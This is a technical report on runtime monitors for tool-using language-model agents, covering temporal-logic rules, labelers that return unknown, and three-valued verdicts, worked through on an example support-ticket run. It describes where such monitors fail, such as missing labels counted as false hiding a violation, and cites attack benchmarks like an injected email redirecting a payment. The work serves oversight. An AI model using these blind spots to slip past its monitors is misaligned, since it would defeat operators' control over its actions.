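# Monitor verdicts on language-model agents when a proposition's label is unknown

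## Tool calls, labels and two reasons a monitor may not know

A language-model agent is a language model that acts on other software through tools, which are named functions with arguments, such as `send_email`. A surrounding program executes a function whenever the model writes a call to it. Runtime verification, a branch of computer science older than such agents, checks a running system against a written rule by examining each step the system takes, without needing access to its inner workings. Researchers now apply it to agents because a single tool call can do something irreversible, such as making a payment, deleting data or emailing the wrong person.

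Such a check examines the run, also called the trace, which is the sequence of the agent's tool calls and their results, with one position per call. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) store a tool's result in the record of the call that produced it, rather than giving it its own position. The result field stays empty until the tool returns. "The next position" therefore always means the agent's next action.

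A proposition is a yes-or-no statement about one tool call, for example "this email contains customer data". A labeler assigns a truth value to each proposition at each call. It may be a few lines of code, a trained classifier or another language model. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) also counts unit tests and human feedback as labelers. The monitor is the program that takes the labels from the run so far and returns a verdict on the rule.

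Alamdari and colleagues tested whether language models can read a whole log and judge if the agent broke a rule. The models' accuracy drops markedly as the relevant events lie further apart and as the number of rules and propositions grows. They propose using the language model to label single events and a logical procedure to handle their order.

### Rules about order

Many rules for agents concern the order of actions. For example, a shop must not ship a product until someone has confirmed the payment. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), gives the example that authentication must come before data access. A monitor can't check such a rule by looking at a single call. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), describes two banking runs with the same three calls (read the inbox, look up past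 transactions, send money). In one run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number the transaction lookup had returned. In the other, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an attacker's email. To tell the two runs apart, a monitor needs to know what came before the transfer.

Kekatos and colleagues grant that a programmer could handle many such cases with a flag in ordinary code ("approval seen: yes"). They still argue for logic because a rule in a formal language has one fixed meaning and an existing engine can check it, whereas custom code has to be written and audited again for each application.

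The usual language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for verifying programs. It has the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), plus operators that refer to other positions in the run. This report uses seven of these operators, three of which refer to the past.

| Operator | Name | True at a given call when … |
|---|---|---|
| G p | always | p is true at this call and at every later one. |
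| F p | eventually | p is true at this call or at some later one. |
| X p | next | p is true at the next call. |
| p U q | until | q is true at this call or a later one, and p is true at every call from this one up to that point. |
| O p | once | p is true at this call or at some earlier one. |
| Y p | previous | there is a call just before this one, and p is true at it. |
| p S q | since | q is true at this call or an earlier one, and p is true at every call after that, up to and including this one. |

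The seven operators are not all independent. *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes by Bollig (2026), starts from strict versions of U and S alone. Strict U requires q at some later call, strict S requires q at some earlier call, and both require p only at the calls strictly in between. X p is then "false until p". Since "false" holds at no call, there can be no calls in between, so p must hold at the very next one. Y comes from S in the same way. Replacing "false" with "true" and including the current call gives F from U and O from S. G p is ¬F¬p.

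Definitions vary a little between papers. *ShieldAgent* (2025) requires the left side of U to hold also at the call where the right side comes true, which the usual definition does not. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) lets a rule restrict "previous" to events about the same order or customer, so an unrelated call in between makes no difference. The table above follows the usual reading, in which every call counts.

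### An example run

Suppose an agent works on a customer's support ticket. It reads the customer's record, asks a manager for permission, emails customer data to an outside address, updates the ticket, asks the manager again, sends a second email and writes a log entry. Four propositions describe each call:

- s: the call sends an external email
- c: it contains customer data
- a: it records an approval
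- g: it writes an audit entry

| Call | Tool | s | c | a | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_record` | false | – | false | false |
| 2 | `ask_manager` | false | – | **unknown** | false |
| 3 | `send_email` | true | true | false | false |
| 4 | `update_ticket` | false | – | false | **unknown** |
| 5 | `ask_manager` | false | – | true | false |
| 6 | `send_email` | true | true | false | false |
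| 7 | `write_log` | false | – | false | true |

The dashes mark calls where c makes no difference, because c appears in the rules only as part of "s and c", which is false whenever s is false. The two unknowns, written U from here on, mark facts that the labeler could not determine. The labeler could not tell whether the manager approved at call 2 or whether the ticket system wrote an audit entry at call 4.

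Three rules apply to the run.

- **Rule A**: no customer-data email before some approval has been given. G((s ∧ c) → O a)
- **Rule B**: the call just before each customer-data email must be an approval. G((s ∧ c) → Y a)
- **Rule C**: every customer-data email is eventually followed by an audit entry. G((s ∧ c) → F g)

Rule A accepts an approval of any age. Even a harmless `read_record` between the manager's answer and the email would break Rule B. Both rules depend only on past events, so whether an email is permitted is already settled when the agent proposes it. Rule C depends on calls that come after the proposal.

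Working systems have rules similar to all three. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) has a travel-booking rule of the same form as Rule A: the agent may not book a train or flight until it has checked the distance. The rule is written with "weak until", a form of U that also allows the agent never to check the distance, provided that it never books either. Rule C requires a response at some time after a trigger. Xiao and colleagues treat this pattern as a standard type of obligation and give the example of sending a confirmation message after each refund.

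### Labels from code and labels from judgement

Only one of the four propositions, s, is easy to label. The tool's name shows that the call sends an email, and the recipient's domain shows whether the address is external. Xiao and colleagues restrict their monitor to similar tests: whether the agent invoked a certain tool, whether an argument or result matches a text pattern, and how often a tool has run. These tests are deterministic, so the same run always gets the same labels.

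A deterministic method can still be wrong. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools into risk classes by keywords in their names, and the classes matched a hand-made classification for 47 of 54 tools. At one stage, the keyword "ack", meant to catch acknowledgements, matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack.

The other three propositions depend on what a text means. Customer data in an email body need not follow any pattern. The manager's approval is free text in the result of `ask_manager`, and the tool's name shows only that the agent asked. For g, a tool named `write_log` is a fair sign of an audit entry, but the returned message may be the only evidence of whether `update_ticket` writes one as a side effect. MENTOR uses code to evaluate the structured arguments and a labeler model to turn the task description and free-text results into labels that code can use.

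The number of approvals found in a set of runs can depend heavily on how the text is read. Kekatos and colleagues searched for approvals in STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks in which each call looks innocent by itself. They found approvals in 6 attacks by searching tool names, in 70 by a loose keyword search of the users' messages, and in 39 by a strict search for words that actually grant permission. The messages that pass the loose search but fail the strict one are the hard cases for a labeler that has to answer yes or no.

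### Why a labeler abstains

To abstain is to return "unknown" in place of true or false. The ordinary causes are mundane:

- The text is ambiguous. A manager who replies "should be fine, I think" has perhaps approved and perhaps not.
- The tool's output is truncated, or never arrives. Sankar and colleagues design for this case: their system records a permitted call before the tool runs, so that the agent cannot repeat a single-use operation while the outcome of the first attempt is unknown.
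- The labeler runs out of time.
- The labeler does produce an answer, but with a confidence below the level that the operator requires.

Monitors of other kinds of systems also face these problems. *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* (Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) calls traces with gaps a common challenge in real-world systems, since runtime verification typically requires a complete trace. A timeout resembles an older case discussed in *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci, 2013), in which the monitor deliberately skips some events to save computing time and the result becomes uncertain. Gaps can also come from disagreement. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) merges the records of several observers into one trace and leaves a gap wherever two of them differ. An operator who runs two labelers on the same email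 could also leave a gap where their labels differ.

### An unfinished run and a missing label

Bollig names two limits on what a monitor can establish. The monitor has only a finite beginning of the run, and it typically observes only some of the propositions. Either limit can leave a rule undecided, and the two are easy to confuse because the correct verdict in both cases is "don't know".

Just after call 3, the email has gone out and no audit entry has followed. A monitor cannot yet decide Rule C, because the agent has not made the calls that would settle whether an entry will follow. Monitors have long had a verdict for this situation, the "inconclusive" (?) of the three-valued semantics LTL3, which the later RV-LTL refines.

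At the same moment, whether call 3 broke Rule A is already settled, because it depends only on calls 1 to 3, which are over. The email was permitted if the manager approved at call 2 and broke the rule if not, but the monitor does not know whether the manager approved.

The two kinds of uncertainty have different remedies. When a run is unfinished, later calls may settle the verdict, as call 7 does by supplying the audit entry that Rule C requires. Later calls cannot resolve the uncertainty about call 2. The approval at call 5 is clear, but it comes after the first email and so does not count as approval for it. It would help to have a better labeler re-examine call 2, or a person phone the manager. Just after call 4, Rule C is unresolved for both reasons, because the audit entry may already exist unrecognised or may be still to come.

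### When absent means false

Most monitors cannot record that a label is missing. The textbook format for a run lists the propositions that are true at each position, and any proposition not listed counts as false. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, identify this as a critical assumption of the standard approach. The assumption is sensible when the monitor has full access to a program's state, because every unlisted proposition is then false. Monitors for agents, including TRAC by Alamdari and colleagues, have inherited the format. But when a labeler can abstain, a proposition may be unlisted because it is false or because the labeler abstained, and the format does not distinguish the two.

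In the example run, the list for call 1 is empty. The list for call 2 is also empty, because the labeler did not return a as true. The list for call 3 contains s and c, so "s and c" is true at that call. Since a is not in any of the three lists, the monitor evaluates O a as false, and the implication fails at call 3. G requires the implication to hold at every call, so Rule A fails too. No later event can change this result, so the monitor reports a violation.

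But if the manager did approve at call 2, there was no violation at call 3 or anywhere else in the run. The report doesn't show that a guess replaced a label, so readers can't distinguish it from a report based on a clear refusal.

Treating a missing label as false errs on the side of caution for a, but not for every proposition. It can raise a false alarm when the missing proposition excuses the action, as a does, and can hide a violation when the missing proposition triggers the rule, as c does. If the labeler had timed out on c at call 3, the same convention would have recorded the email as free of customer data. "s and c" would then have been false, and Rule A would have held at that call whether or not anyone had approved anything.

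A single short trace can produce both errors. Ferrando and Malvone use a simulated rover that inspects barrels in a nuclear facility. One rule forbids the rover from abandoning its mission when there is no gamma radiation. In the sample trace, the rover returns to base at a position where gamma radiation is not on the list, so the standard monitor declares the rule violated. Another property requires the rover to inspect a barrel at some point, find no cut in it and move on to the next. No cut is listed at the first barrel, so the monitor declares the property permanently satisfied. Both verdicts are correct if the sensors worked, but the violation would be unfounded if the radiation sensor had failed, and the satisfaction would be unfounded if the camera had.

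Kekatos and colleagues checked rules shaped like Rule A (a risky action requires an earlier approval) on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. The rules fired on 36 of 123 runs that contained no attack (29.3%). In AgentDojo, the user writes one message at the start and never gets another turn, so the runs contain no approvals. The condition O a was therefore correctly labeled false everywhere, and the rules amounted to a ban on risky actions. The figure shows how a rule like A behaves when a can never be true, but gives little evidence of how often a labeler misses a real approval.

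Their count for τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, is more relevant to that question. None of its 26 tools is an approval tool, so a labeler that relied on tool names would find no approval in any of the 1,980 recorded runs. In 1,039 of those runs (52.5%), the user explicitly gives written permission before the agent changes anything. Under the usual convention, the labeler would record all of these approvals as false.

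The remedy begins with a record format that separates unknown from false. Ferrando and Malvone replace each proposition p with two, one for "p is true" and one for "p is false". If neither is present, the monitor has no information about p. Sankar and colleagues treat missing or malformed data as an error rather than as false, and their system permits a call only if the evaluation ran without errors. Otherwise, they point out, a "not" or an "or" in the rule could turn missing evidence into an authorisation.

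## Verdicts on an unfinished run whose labels are all known

Suppose for now that the labeler had filled both gaps in the example run, recording that the manager approved at call 2 and that the ticket system wrote an audit entry at call 4. A problem remains because linear temporal logic defines truth for infinite sequences, and after call 3 the monitor has received only three calls.

### LTL3

Many earlier monitors answered yes or no anyway. On a weak view, a rule holds as long as nothing has gone wrong yet. On a strong view, it holds only once the observed calls have established it. In 2006 Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Monitoring of real-time properties*, objected that each view misleads on some rules. Take the rule that the agent never sends an external email, G ¬s. A weak monitor reports success after every call without an email, although the next call may be one. Their replacement,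 LTL3, has three verdicts. Given the finite run u seen so far, the verdict on a rule φ is

- **true** if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ,
- **false** if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ,
- **inconclusive (?)** otherwise.

"Every continuation" includes sequences that the agent would never produce, because the monitor has no model of the agent. A verdict of true or false holds for all of them, so it is final, and the monitor gives it at the earliest call at which the observations justify it. Bauer and colleagues wrote the definition for future operators only, but it works equally well for the past operators O and Y, since a continuation adds calls at the end without changing the past.

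### Building the monitor

A program cannot try all of the infinitely many continuations in the definition, so Bauer and colleagues translate the rule into a finite machine before the run starts. The steps are easiest to follow on Rule A. Below, a "data email" is a call at which s and c are both true.

1. Write down the rule and its negation. The negation of Rule A is that the agent at some point sends a data email with no approval so far.
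2. Translate each formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite graph of states that processes an infinite sequence call by call and accepts it if some path through the graph visits an accepting state infinitely often. The automaton for Rule A starts in the state "no approval yet" and moves at the first approval to "approved", where it stays. Both states are accepting. A data email without an approval has no arrow out of "no approval yet", so there the automaton gets stuck. The automaton for the negation also starts in "no approval yet", but it moves to "breached" at an unapproved data email and gets stuck at an approval. Only "breached" is accepting.
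3. For each state, check whether the automaton would accept any infinite sequence at all if it started there. In this example all four states pass. The start state of the negation passes because a breach is still possible from it.
4. Treat each graph as an ordinary automaton on finite runs, with the states that passed as its accepting states. The automaton for the rule now accepts the finite runs that can still turn out well, and the automaton for the negation accepts those that can still turn out badly.
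5. Make both automata deterministic, so that each finite run leads to a single state. The standard method uses sets of old states as the new states.
6. Run the two side by side as one machine. It outputs "true" once the automaton for the negation rejects the run, "false" once the automaton for the rule rejects it, and "?" while both accept. Then merge any states that behave alike.

The resulting machine for Rule A has three states, one for each verdict. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, the journal version of this work, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart obtain a machine of the same shape for the rule that a C++ program must not start a thread before initialisation has finished.

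In the worst case, step 2 produces an automaton exponentially larger than the formula and step 5 adds a second exponential increase, so a rule of length n may need on the order of 2^(2^n) states. Kupferman and Vardi had already proved that some rules need machines of doubly exponential size. A monitor can avoid storing the deterministic automata by tracking the set of states that the run could have reached so far.

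Monitor size has mattered little in practice. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 formulas from a published collection of real specifications. For 54 of them, the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula. For the other 43, the monitor shrank to a single state that always outputs "?", so it can never report that the formula is satisfied or violated.

### Presumably true and presumably false

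Rule C is of this kind. After any number of calls, the agent could still satisfy the rule by writing audit entries for ever, or violate it by sending data emails for ever without another entry. The LTL3 verdict is therefore "?" after every call, both for Rule C and for its negation. If the rule required the entry within, say, two calls of the email, a monitor could detect a late entry as a violation.

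In *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2008), Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart call such an outcome "quite ugly", since requirements of the form "every request eventually gets a response" are common. They wanted a verdict that distinguishes a run with a pending request from a run with none, so they borrowed FLTL, a version of the logic for finite runs, from Manna and Pnueli.

FLTL treats the last observed call as the end of the run. It has two "next" operators: the ordinary, strong X p is false at the last call because no next call exists, and a weak version is true there. So F p is true if p is true at some observed call, and G p is true if p is true at every observed call. This suits a finished run. On a run in progress, FLTL used alone has the same fault as the weak monitor above, because it makes G ¬s true after one harmless call.

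RV-LTL combines the two logics, and consults FLTL only where LTL3 is undecided.

| LTL3 verdict | FLTL verdict | RV-LTL verdict |
|---|---|---|
| true | (not needed) | true |
| false | (not needed) | false |
| ? | true | presumably true |
| ? | false | presumably false |

To compute it, a program runs an LTL3 monitor and an FLTL monitor in parallel. The worst-case size remains doubly exponential.

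### The three rules on the example run

With the two gaps filled as assumed above, the verdicts after each call are as follows.

| After call | True labels | Rule A: LTL3 | Rule A: RV-LTL | Rule B: LTL3 | Rule B: RV-LTL | Rule C: LTL3 | Rule C: RV-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | ? | presumably true | ? | presumably true | ? | presumably true |
| 2 | a | true | true | ? | presumably true | ? | presumably true |
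| 3 | s, c | true | true | ? | presumably true | ? | presumably false |
| 4 | g | true | true | ? | presumably true | ? | presumably true |
| 5 | a | true | true | ? | presumably true | ? | presumably true |
| 6 | s, c | true | true | ? | presumably true | ? | presumably false |
| 7 | g | true | true | ? | presumably true | ? | presumably true |

Rule A becomes true at call 2, before the agent has sent anything. O a holds at every call after the first approval, so no continuation can break the rule, and the monitor can switch off.

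Rules B and C stay at "?" throughout, but a monitor for Rule B is still worth running because any data email that does not come straight after an approval would turn its verdict to false. If the manager had refused at call 2, Rules A and B would have been false from call 3 onwards. The LTL3 monitor for Rule C can never report anything but "?". RV-LTL is more useful here because its verdict changes to "presumably false" when an email goes out and returns to "presumably true" when the entry appears, so an operator can see when an entry is still missing. If the run ends at call 7, the FLTL part of the verdict becomes the final answer, and Rule C holds.

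The presumptive verdicts are weaker than they sound. Rule B can be rated "presumably true" and then be violated at the very next call. Presumptive verdicts also depend on how a rule is written. In ordinary LTL, ¬X a and X ¬a both mean that the next call is not an approval, but at the last observed call RV-LTL rates ¬X a presumably true and X ¬a presumably false. A developer who rewrites a rule using the standard laws of LTL can therefore flip a presumptive verdict, but never a definite one.

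### Why "?" has no truth table

The LTL3 verdict on a rule cannot always be computed from the verdicts on its parts, even when the parts are joined by "or". At the start of a run, before any audit entry, F g is inconclusive because an entry may or may not come. Its negation ¬F g is inconclusive for the same reason. Yet "F g or ¬F g" is true, since every continuation satisfies one side or the other. If we replace ¬F g with F a, "an approval eventually comes", both parts are still inconclusive, but now the whole rule is inconclusive too, because the agent may do neither. No table that maps verdicts to verdicts can handle both cases, since it would have to return "true" and "inconclusive" for the same pair of inputs.

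Bauer and colleagues concluded that LTL3 could not be defined by building up from the parts of a formula. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024) refute that claim in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*. They assign each formula two sets of runs, finite or infinite: those that suffice to establish it and those that suffice to refute it. For "or", they take the union of the two establishing sets and then add every finite run whose infinite continuations all lie in that union. Take "F g or ¬F g". Runs that contain an audit entry establish F g, and infinite runs without one establish ¬F g. Together these cover every infinite run, so even the empty run is added and the verdict is true from the start. For "F g or F a", the union leaves out the infinite runs with neither event, so a finite run that has had neither so far is not added.

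The result agrees with the original definition of LTL3 in every case, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL has checked the proofs. On this account, "?" marks the absence of a truth value because the run does not yet belong to either set. This matters when a monitor must also handle unknown labels, because Kleene's tables, the usual three-valued ones, treat the third value as a truth value that connectives can combine.

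In *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026), an extended version, Amjad and colleagues describe RV-LTL as an ad-hoc layering whose presumptive answers are not guaranteed to be sound. They also examine formula progression, an alternative to automata that rewrites the rule after each call into what the rest of the run must satisfy. After call 3, Rule C becomes "F g, and Rule C from here on". Call 4 satisfies F g, so only Rule C remains. The monitor reports true when the remaining formula is a tautology and false when it is a contradiction. These verdicts match LTL3 only if the program detects every tautology and contradiction, which takes a lot of computation. A faster simplifier that processes one call at a time can delay a verdict but cannot make it wrong. For example, it detects that "X a or X ¬a" is certain to hold only after the next call.

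### Predicting the verdict instead

*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) tries to get a usable answer on rules like C by assuming that the system is an unknown Markov chain, which has finitely many states and in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. The monitor is given a lower bound p on the probability of every possible transition. It builds the chain that makes the observed run most likely, which contains only the states and transitions seen so far. In that chain, a continuation of the run satisfies the rule with probability 0 or 1, and the monitor predicts false or true accordingly. If the latest state is new, the monitor still outputs "?", unless LTL3 already gives a definite verdict.

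Each prediction has a confidence score of (1/(1 − p))^m, where m is the number of times the run has left the least-visited state in the loop where it now seems to be caught. A score of 10 means that the observed run is at least ten times as likely under the monitor's chain as under any chain in which the prediction might fail. With probability 1, the prediction eventually becomes correct and the score grows without limit.

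Suppose the state in the example run consists of only the four labels. Calls 1 to 4 each bring a new state, so the monitor outputs "?". From call 5 on, the run appears to cycle through approval, email and audit entry, and the prediction for Rule C is true. It stays true at call 6, where RV-LTL gives "presumably false", because the only earlier email was followed immediately by an audit entry. With p = 0.1 the score is about 1.1, which is close to no evidence. Fifty departures from the least-visited state would raise it to about 194, but few agent runs are that repetitive. An agent's next call also depends on everything in its context, so the four labels represent its state poorly. The method seems better suited to a long-running service than to a single support ticket.

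### No input for an unknown label

All the verdicts in the table above depend on the assumption about calls 2 and 4. LTL3 and RV-LTL both use the textbook input format, which gives the set of true propositions for each call. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) restates the classical three-valued definition in the same form, starting from a known finite sequence. With four propositions, there are 16 possible sets. A labeler that can also return "unknown" for each proposition has 81 possible outputs, and the monitor accepts none of the 65 that contain an "unknown".

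The "?" verdict is an output, so it does not fill this gap. At call 2, someone must give the monitor either the set containing a or the empty set. With either input, the verdict on Rule A after call 3 is true or false rather than "?", because "?" covers only uncertainty about what the agent may do next.

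## How one unknown label passes through temporal operators

*Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) presents a monitor that accepts calls with missing labels. The monitor is meant for distributed systems, where the network can delay, reorder or lose components' reports of their actions. Its record can therefore have gaps in the middle, whereas LTL3 allows only for events that are still to come. A labeler that abstains leaves a similar gap in the record of an agent's run. In the monitor's logic, "unknown" is a truth value that any part of a rule can take, and the monitor computes the value of the whole rule from the values of its parts.

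### Kleene's tables

The logician Stephen Kleene proposed the tables for combining the three values in 1938. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* gives his motive as partiality in computation, meaning that some computations never return an answer. Suppose one program computes p, another computes q, and the program for q is still running. If p is false, "p and q" is false whatever the value of q. If p is true, "p and q" depends on q and is unknown for now. Kleene's "strong" tables apply this reasoning to every connective.

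| p | q | ¬p | p ∧ q | p ∨ q | p → q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true | true |
| true | U | false | U | true | U |
| true | false | false | false | true | false |
| U | true | U | U | true | true |
| U | U | U | U | U | U |
| U | false | U | false | U | U |
| false | true | true | false | true | true |
| false | U | true | false | U | true |
| false | false | true | false | false | true |

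Two of the other three-valued tables would work badly in a monitor. In weak Kleene logic, any unknown input makes the output unknown, as the encyclopedia entry *Many-Valued Logics* explains. Call 1 of the example run reads a record and sends nothing, so s is false. If the labeler had left c unknown there, weak Kleene logic would make "s and c" unknown too, and Rule A would be in doubt because of a call that cannot break it.

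The other alternative is Jan Łukasiewicz's logic. *Towards Proved Formal Specification and Verification of STL Operators as Synchronous Observers* (Bellanger, Garoche and colleagues, 2023) notes that it differs from Kleene's mainly on "U → U", which Łukasiewicz makes true and Kleene leaves unknown. The paper uses Kleene's version for its monitors. If an email goes out while the labeler knows neither whether it contains customer data nor whether anyone approved it, Łukasiewicz's table would count the email as compliant with Rule A.

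### Two ways to order the values

A program can compute the values in all nine rows from the truth order false < U < true alone. "And" is the minimum of its two inputs, "or" is the maximum, "not" reverses the order, and p → q is the maximum of ¬p and q.

A second order, the information order, ranks values by how much the monitor knows. U lies below both true and false, and neither of those lies below the other, because the monitor knows the same amount in either case. Learning a missing label moves a value up in this order. *Kleene's Logic, Generalized* (Fitting, 1991) relates Kleene's logic to bilattices, which are structures that have both kinds of order.

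U carries no probability, although its position between false and true in the truth order can suggest that an unknown approval has an even chance of being true. Ten unknown approvals joined by "or" have the value U, just as one does.

Basin and colleagues rely on the fact that Kleene's connectives are monotonic in information, a property that links the two orders. If an output is already definite, replacing an unknown input with true or false doesn't change it. For example, "false and U" is false, and it stays false whether U turns out to be true or false. Łukasiewicz's implication lacks this property. It makes "U → U" true, but if the left side turns out to be true and the right side false, the implication becomes false.

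### Minimum, maximum and shift

"Always p" (G p) is an "and" over the calls, so it takes the minimum of p's values, and "eventually p" (F p) is an "or", so it takes the maximum. *Many-Valued Logics* likewise treats "for all" and "there exists" as infinite versions of "and" and "or".

Calls that the agent has not made yet count as calls whose labels are all unknown. Basin and colleagues represent all of them by one open-ended position at the end of the record, for which the monitor has no information. Their record can also contain stretches of time in which it is unknown whether anything happened, which complicates their definitions of "next" and "previous". In an agent run, the program that executes the calls can count them, so only labels are missing and the definitions are simpler. The operators "until" and "since" appear as words in the table because U already stands for the unknown value.

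| Formula | Value at call i | What overrides an unknown |
|---|---|---|
| G p | the minimum of p over call i and all later calls | a definite false at any of these calls |
| F p | the maximum of p over call i and all later calls | a definite true at any of these calls |
| O p | the maximum of p over call i and all earlier calls | a definite true at any of these calls |
| X p | the value of p at call i + 1 | nothing |
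| Y p | the value of p at call i − 1, or false if i is the first call | nothing |
| p until q | q at i, or else p at i and "p until q" at i + 1 | a true q that i reaches through calls where p is true; or a false p that cuts i off from the unknown |
| p since q | q at i, or else p at i and "p since q" at i − 1 | the same, looking backwards |

Under G, one clear breach makes the verdict false, however many other labels are unknown. Without a breach, an unknown label keeps the verdict unknown until someone supplies it. Under F, one clear success makes the verdict true despite any unknown labels, and without a success, an unknown label again leaves the verdict unknown.

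The operator O carries an unknown label forward. If the labeler cannot tell whether the manager approved at call 2, then "some approval so far" is unknown from call 2 until a call where the labeler is certain that the manager approved. It is true from that call on, but the earlier unknown values do not change.

X and Y only shift an unknown by one position. If a is unknown at call 2, Y a is unknown at call 3 and nowhere else. No label at another call can override that unknown, because Y a at call 3 depends only on a at call 2.

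After an unknown label, a "since" formula can become false, whereas an O formula cannot. If r means that a call records the withdrawal of approval, then "not r, since a" means that some approval has been given and no one has withdrawn it since. If a is unknown at call 2, the formula is unknown then and remains so as long as r is false and no clear approval arrives. If the manager clearly withdraws any approval at call 4, the formula becomes false at that call, because an approval given at call 2 would no longer be in force.

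### The three rules, call by call

The next table evaluates Rule A, G((s ∧ c) → O a), on the example run after call 7. Each row is a part of the rule, and the last column stands for all calls the agent has not made yet. The table replaces the dashes in the original label table with unknowns, as if the labeler had never examined c at calls that send no email.

| Part of the rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | later |
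|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | false | false | true | false | false | true | false | U |
| c | U | U | true | U | U | true | U | U |
| a | false | U | false | false | true | false | false | U |
| s ∧ c | false | false | true | false | false | true | false | U |
| O a | false | U | U | U | true | true | true | true |
| (s ∧ c) → O a | true | true | U | true | true | true | true | true |
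| G((s ∧ c) → O a) | U | U | U | true | true | true | true | true |

The verdict on the whole rule is the bottom-left cell, because the rule applies from the first call onwards.

Five of the seven calls have an unknown c, but none of these unknowns affects any row after the fourth, because s is false at those calls. An operator can therefore save money by running an expensive labeler for c only on calls that send external email. On those calls, an unknown c can make the implication unknown if an approval is not yet certain. At call 6 an approval is certain, so the implication would be "U → true", which is true. At call 3 it would be "U → U", which is unknown.

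The unknown a at call 2 does affect the verdict. It makes O a unknown at call 3, where s and c are both true, so the implication there and the whole rule are unknown. After the clear approval at call 5, no future email can break Rule A, and the verdict is unknown only because of the label at call 2. If someone supplies that label, the verdict immediately becomes true or false. Otherwise it stays unknown however long the run continues.

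We can compare the three rules by looking at the implication inside G at the two emails, calls 3 and 6. A dash means the agent has not sent the email yet.

| After call | Rule A, email 3 | Rule A, email 6 | Rule B, email 3 | Rule B, email 6 | Rule C, email 3 | Rule C, email 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | U | – | U | – | U | – |
| 4 | U | – | U | – | U | – |
| 5 | U | – | U | – | U | – |
| 6 | U | true | U | true | U | U |
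| 7 | U | true | U | true | true | true |

Rule B requires an approval at the call just before each email. The email at call 3 depends on call 2, whose label is unknown, and no later call can change that result. The email at call 6 satisfies the rule because the manager clearly approved at call 5. The verdict on Rule B as a whole is unknown after every call, partly because of call 2 and partly because a future email might lack its approval. The verdict can still become false. For example, if the manager had clearly refused at call 5, the email at call 6 would have broken Rule B, whatever the manager said at call 2.

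After call 4, Rule C's "eventually an audit entry" is unknown for the first email, and it would still be unknown if the label at call 4 were a clear "no". At call 7 the agent writes a clear entry, which makes the maximum true for both emails, so the label at call 4 no longer matters. The whole rule still has the value U while the run is open. If the run ends after call 7, the column for later calls drops out and Rule C becomes true, while Rules A and B remain unknown.

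This would change if Rule C required the audit entry within two calls of the email. For the email at call 3, the window would close after call 5. The label is false at calls 3 and 5 and unknown at call 4, so the maximum is U, and the entry at call 7 comes too late to change it. Bellanger and colleagues show that an operator with a time window always has a definite value by the time the window closes, but they assume that the monitor can always evaluate the basic conditions. When a labeler may abstain, closing the window removes the uncertainty about the future, but any label missing inside the window stays missing.

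### Why a definite verdict survives new labels

A refinement of a record supplies missing labels, adds new calls at the end, or both, without changing any existing label. For runs of this kind, the monotonicity theorem of Basin and colleagues reduces to the following.

**Theorem.** If record w refines record v, then at every call in v, each formula's value in v is either U or equal to its value in w.

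True stays true and false stays false, but U may stay U or become true or false. The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. It pairs each call in w with the position in v that it came from, and a newly added call comes from the open-ended position at the end of v.

1. For a single proposition, a definite label in v is also in w, because refining never changes a label.
2. For "not", "and", "or" and "implies", the claim follows from the monotonicity of Kleene's tables. If the parts keep their definite values, so does the whole.
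3. Suppose "p until q" is true at call i in v. Then q is true at some call j, and p is true at every call from i up to the one before j. By the induction hypothesis, all of these values are the same in w, so "p until q" is true there as well.
4. Suppose "p until q" is false at call i in v. Then every possible j fails, either because q is false at j or because p is false somewhere between i and j. These values also carry over to w. A new call in w cannot provide a successful j, because its counterpart in v, the open-ended position, failed even with all its labels unknown.
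5. "Since", X and Y work in the same way, and G, F and O are special cases of "until" and "since".

A companion theorem compares the record with the infinite run in which every label is present. On that run, Kleene evaluation gives the same results as ordinary two-valued logic, so a definite verdict on a record with gaps is the verdict that a monitor with full information would eventually reach.

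Because of the theorem, a monitor that finds Rule B false at call 6 can safely block the agent immediately, without waiting for a person to clarify call 2. The theorem applies to both new calls and late labels, since both are refinements. RV-LTL's presumptive verdicts lack this guarantee.

### What a wrong label does

Basin and colleagues explicitly assume that components correctly report what they observed and that no two reports contradict each other. The link between a definite verdict and the facts depends on both assumptions.

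Suppose the manager did approve at call 2, but a second attempt at labeling returns "false". This is a refinement, because it replaces an unknown with a definite value. Rule A goes from unknown to false, so no definite verdict has been reversed and the theorem holds. But the verdict is wrong, and by monotonicity no further call or missing label can undo it. The only way to correct it is to change a from false to true. That change is not a refinement, so the theorem does not apply, and Rule A changes from false to true.

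*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* distinguishes several kinds of error in a record, including corruption, which replaces one event's set of propositions with another, and loss, which deletes an event. An abstention is neither if the record marks it as one, because the call keeps its place and the record shows which label is missing. The usual practice of counting a missing label as false turns an abstention into a corruption whenever the true label was "true". If a `read_record` between an approval and an email is lost, the approval and the email become adjacent and Rule B appears to hold.

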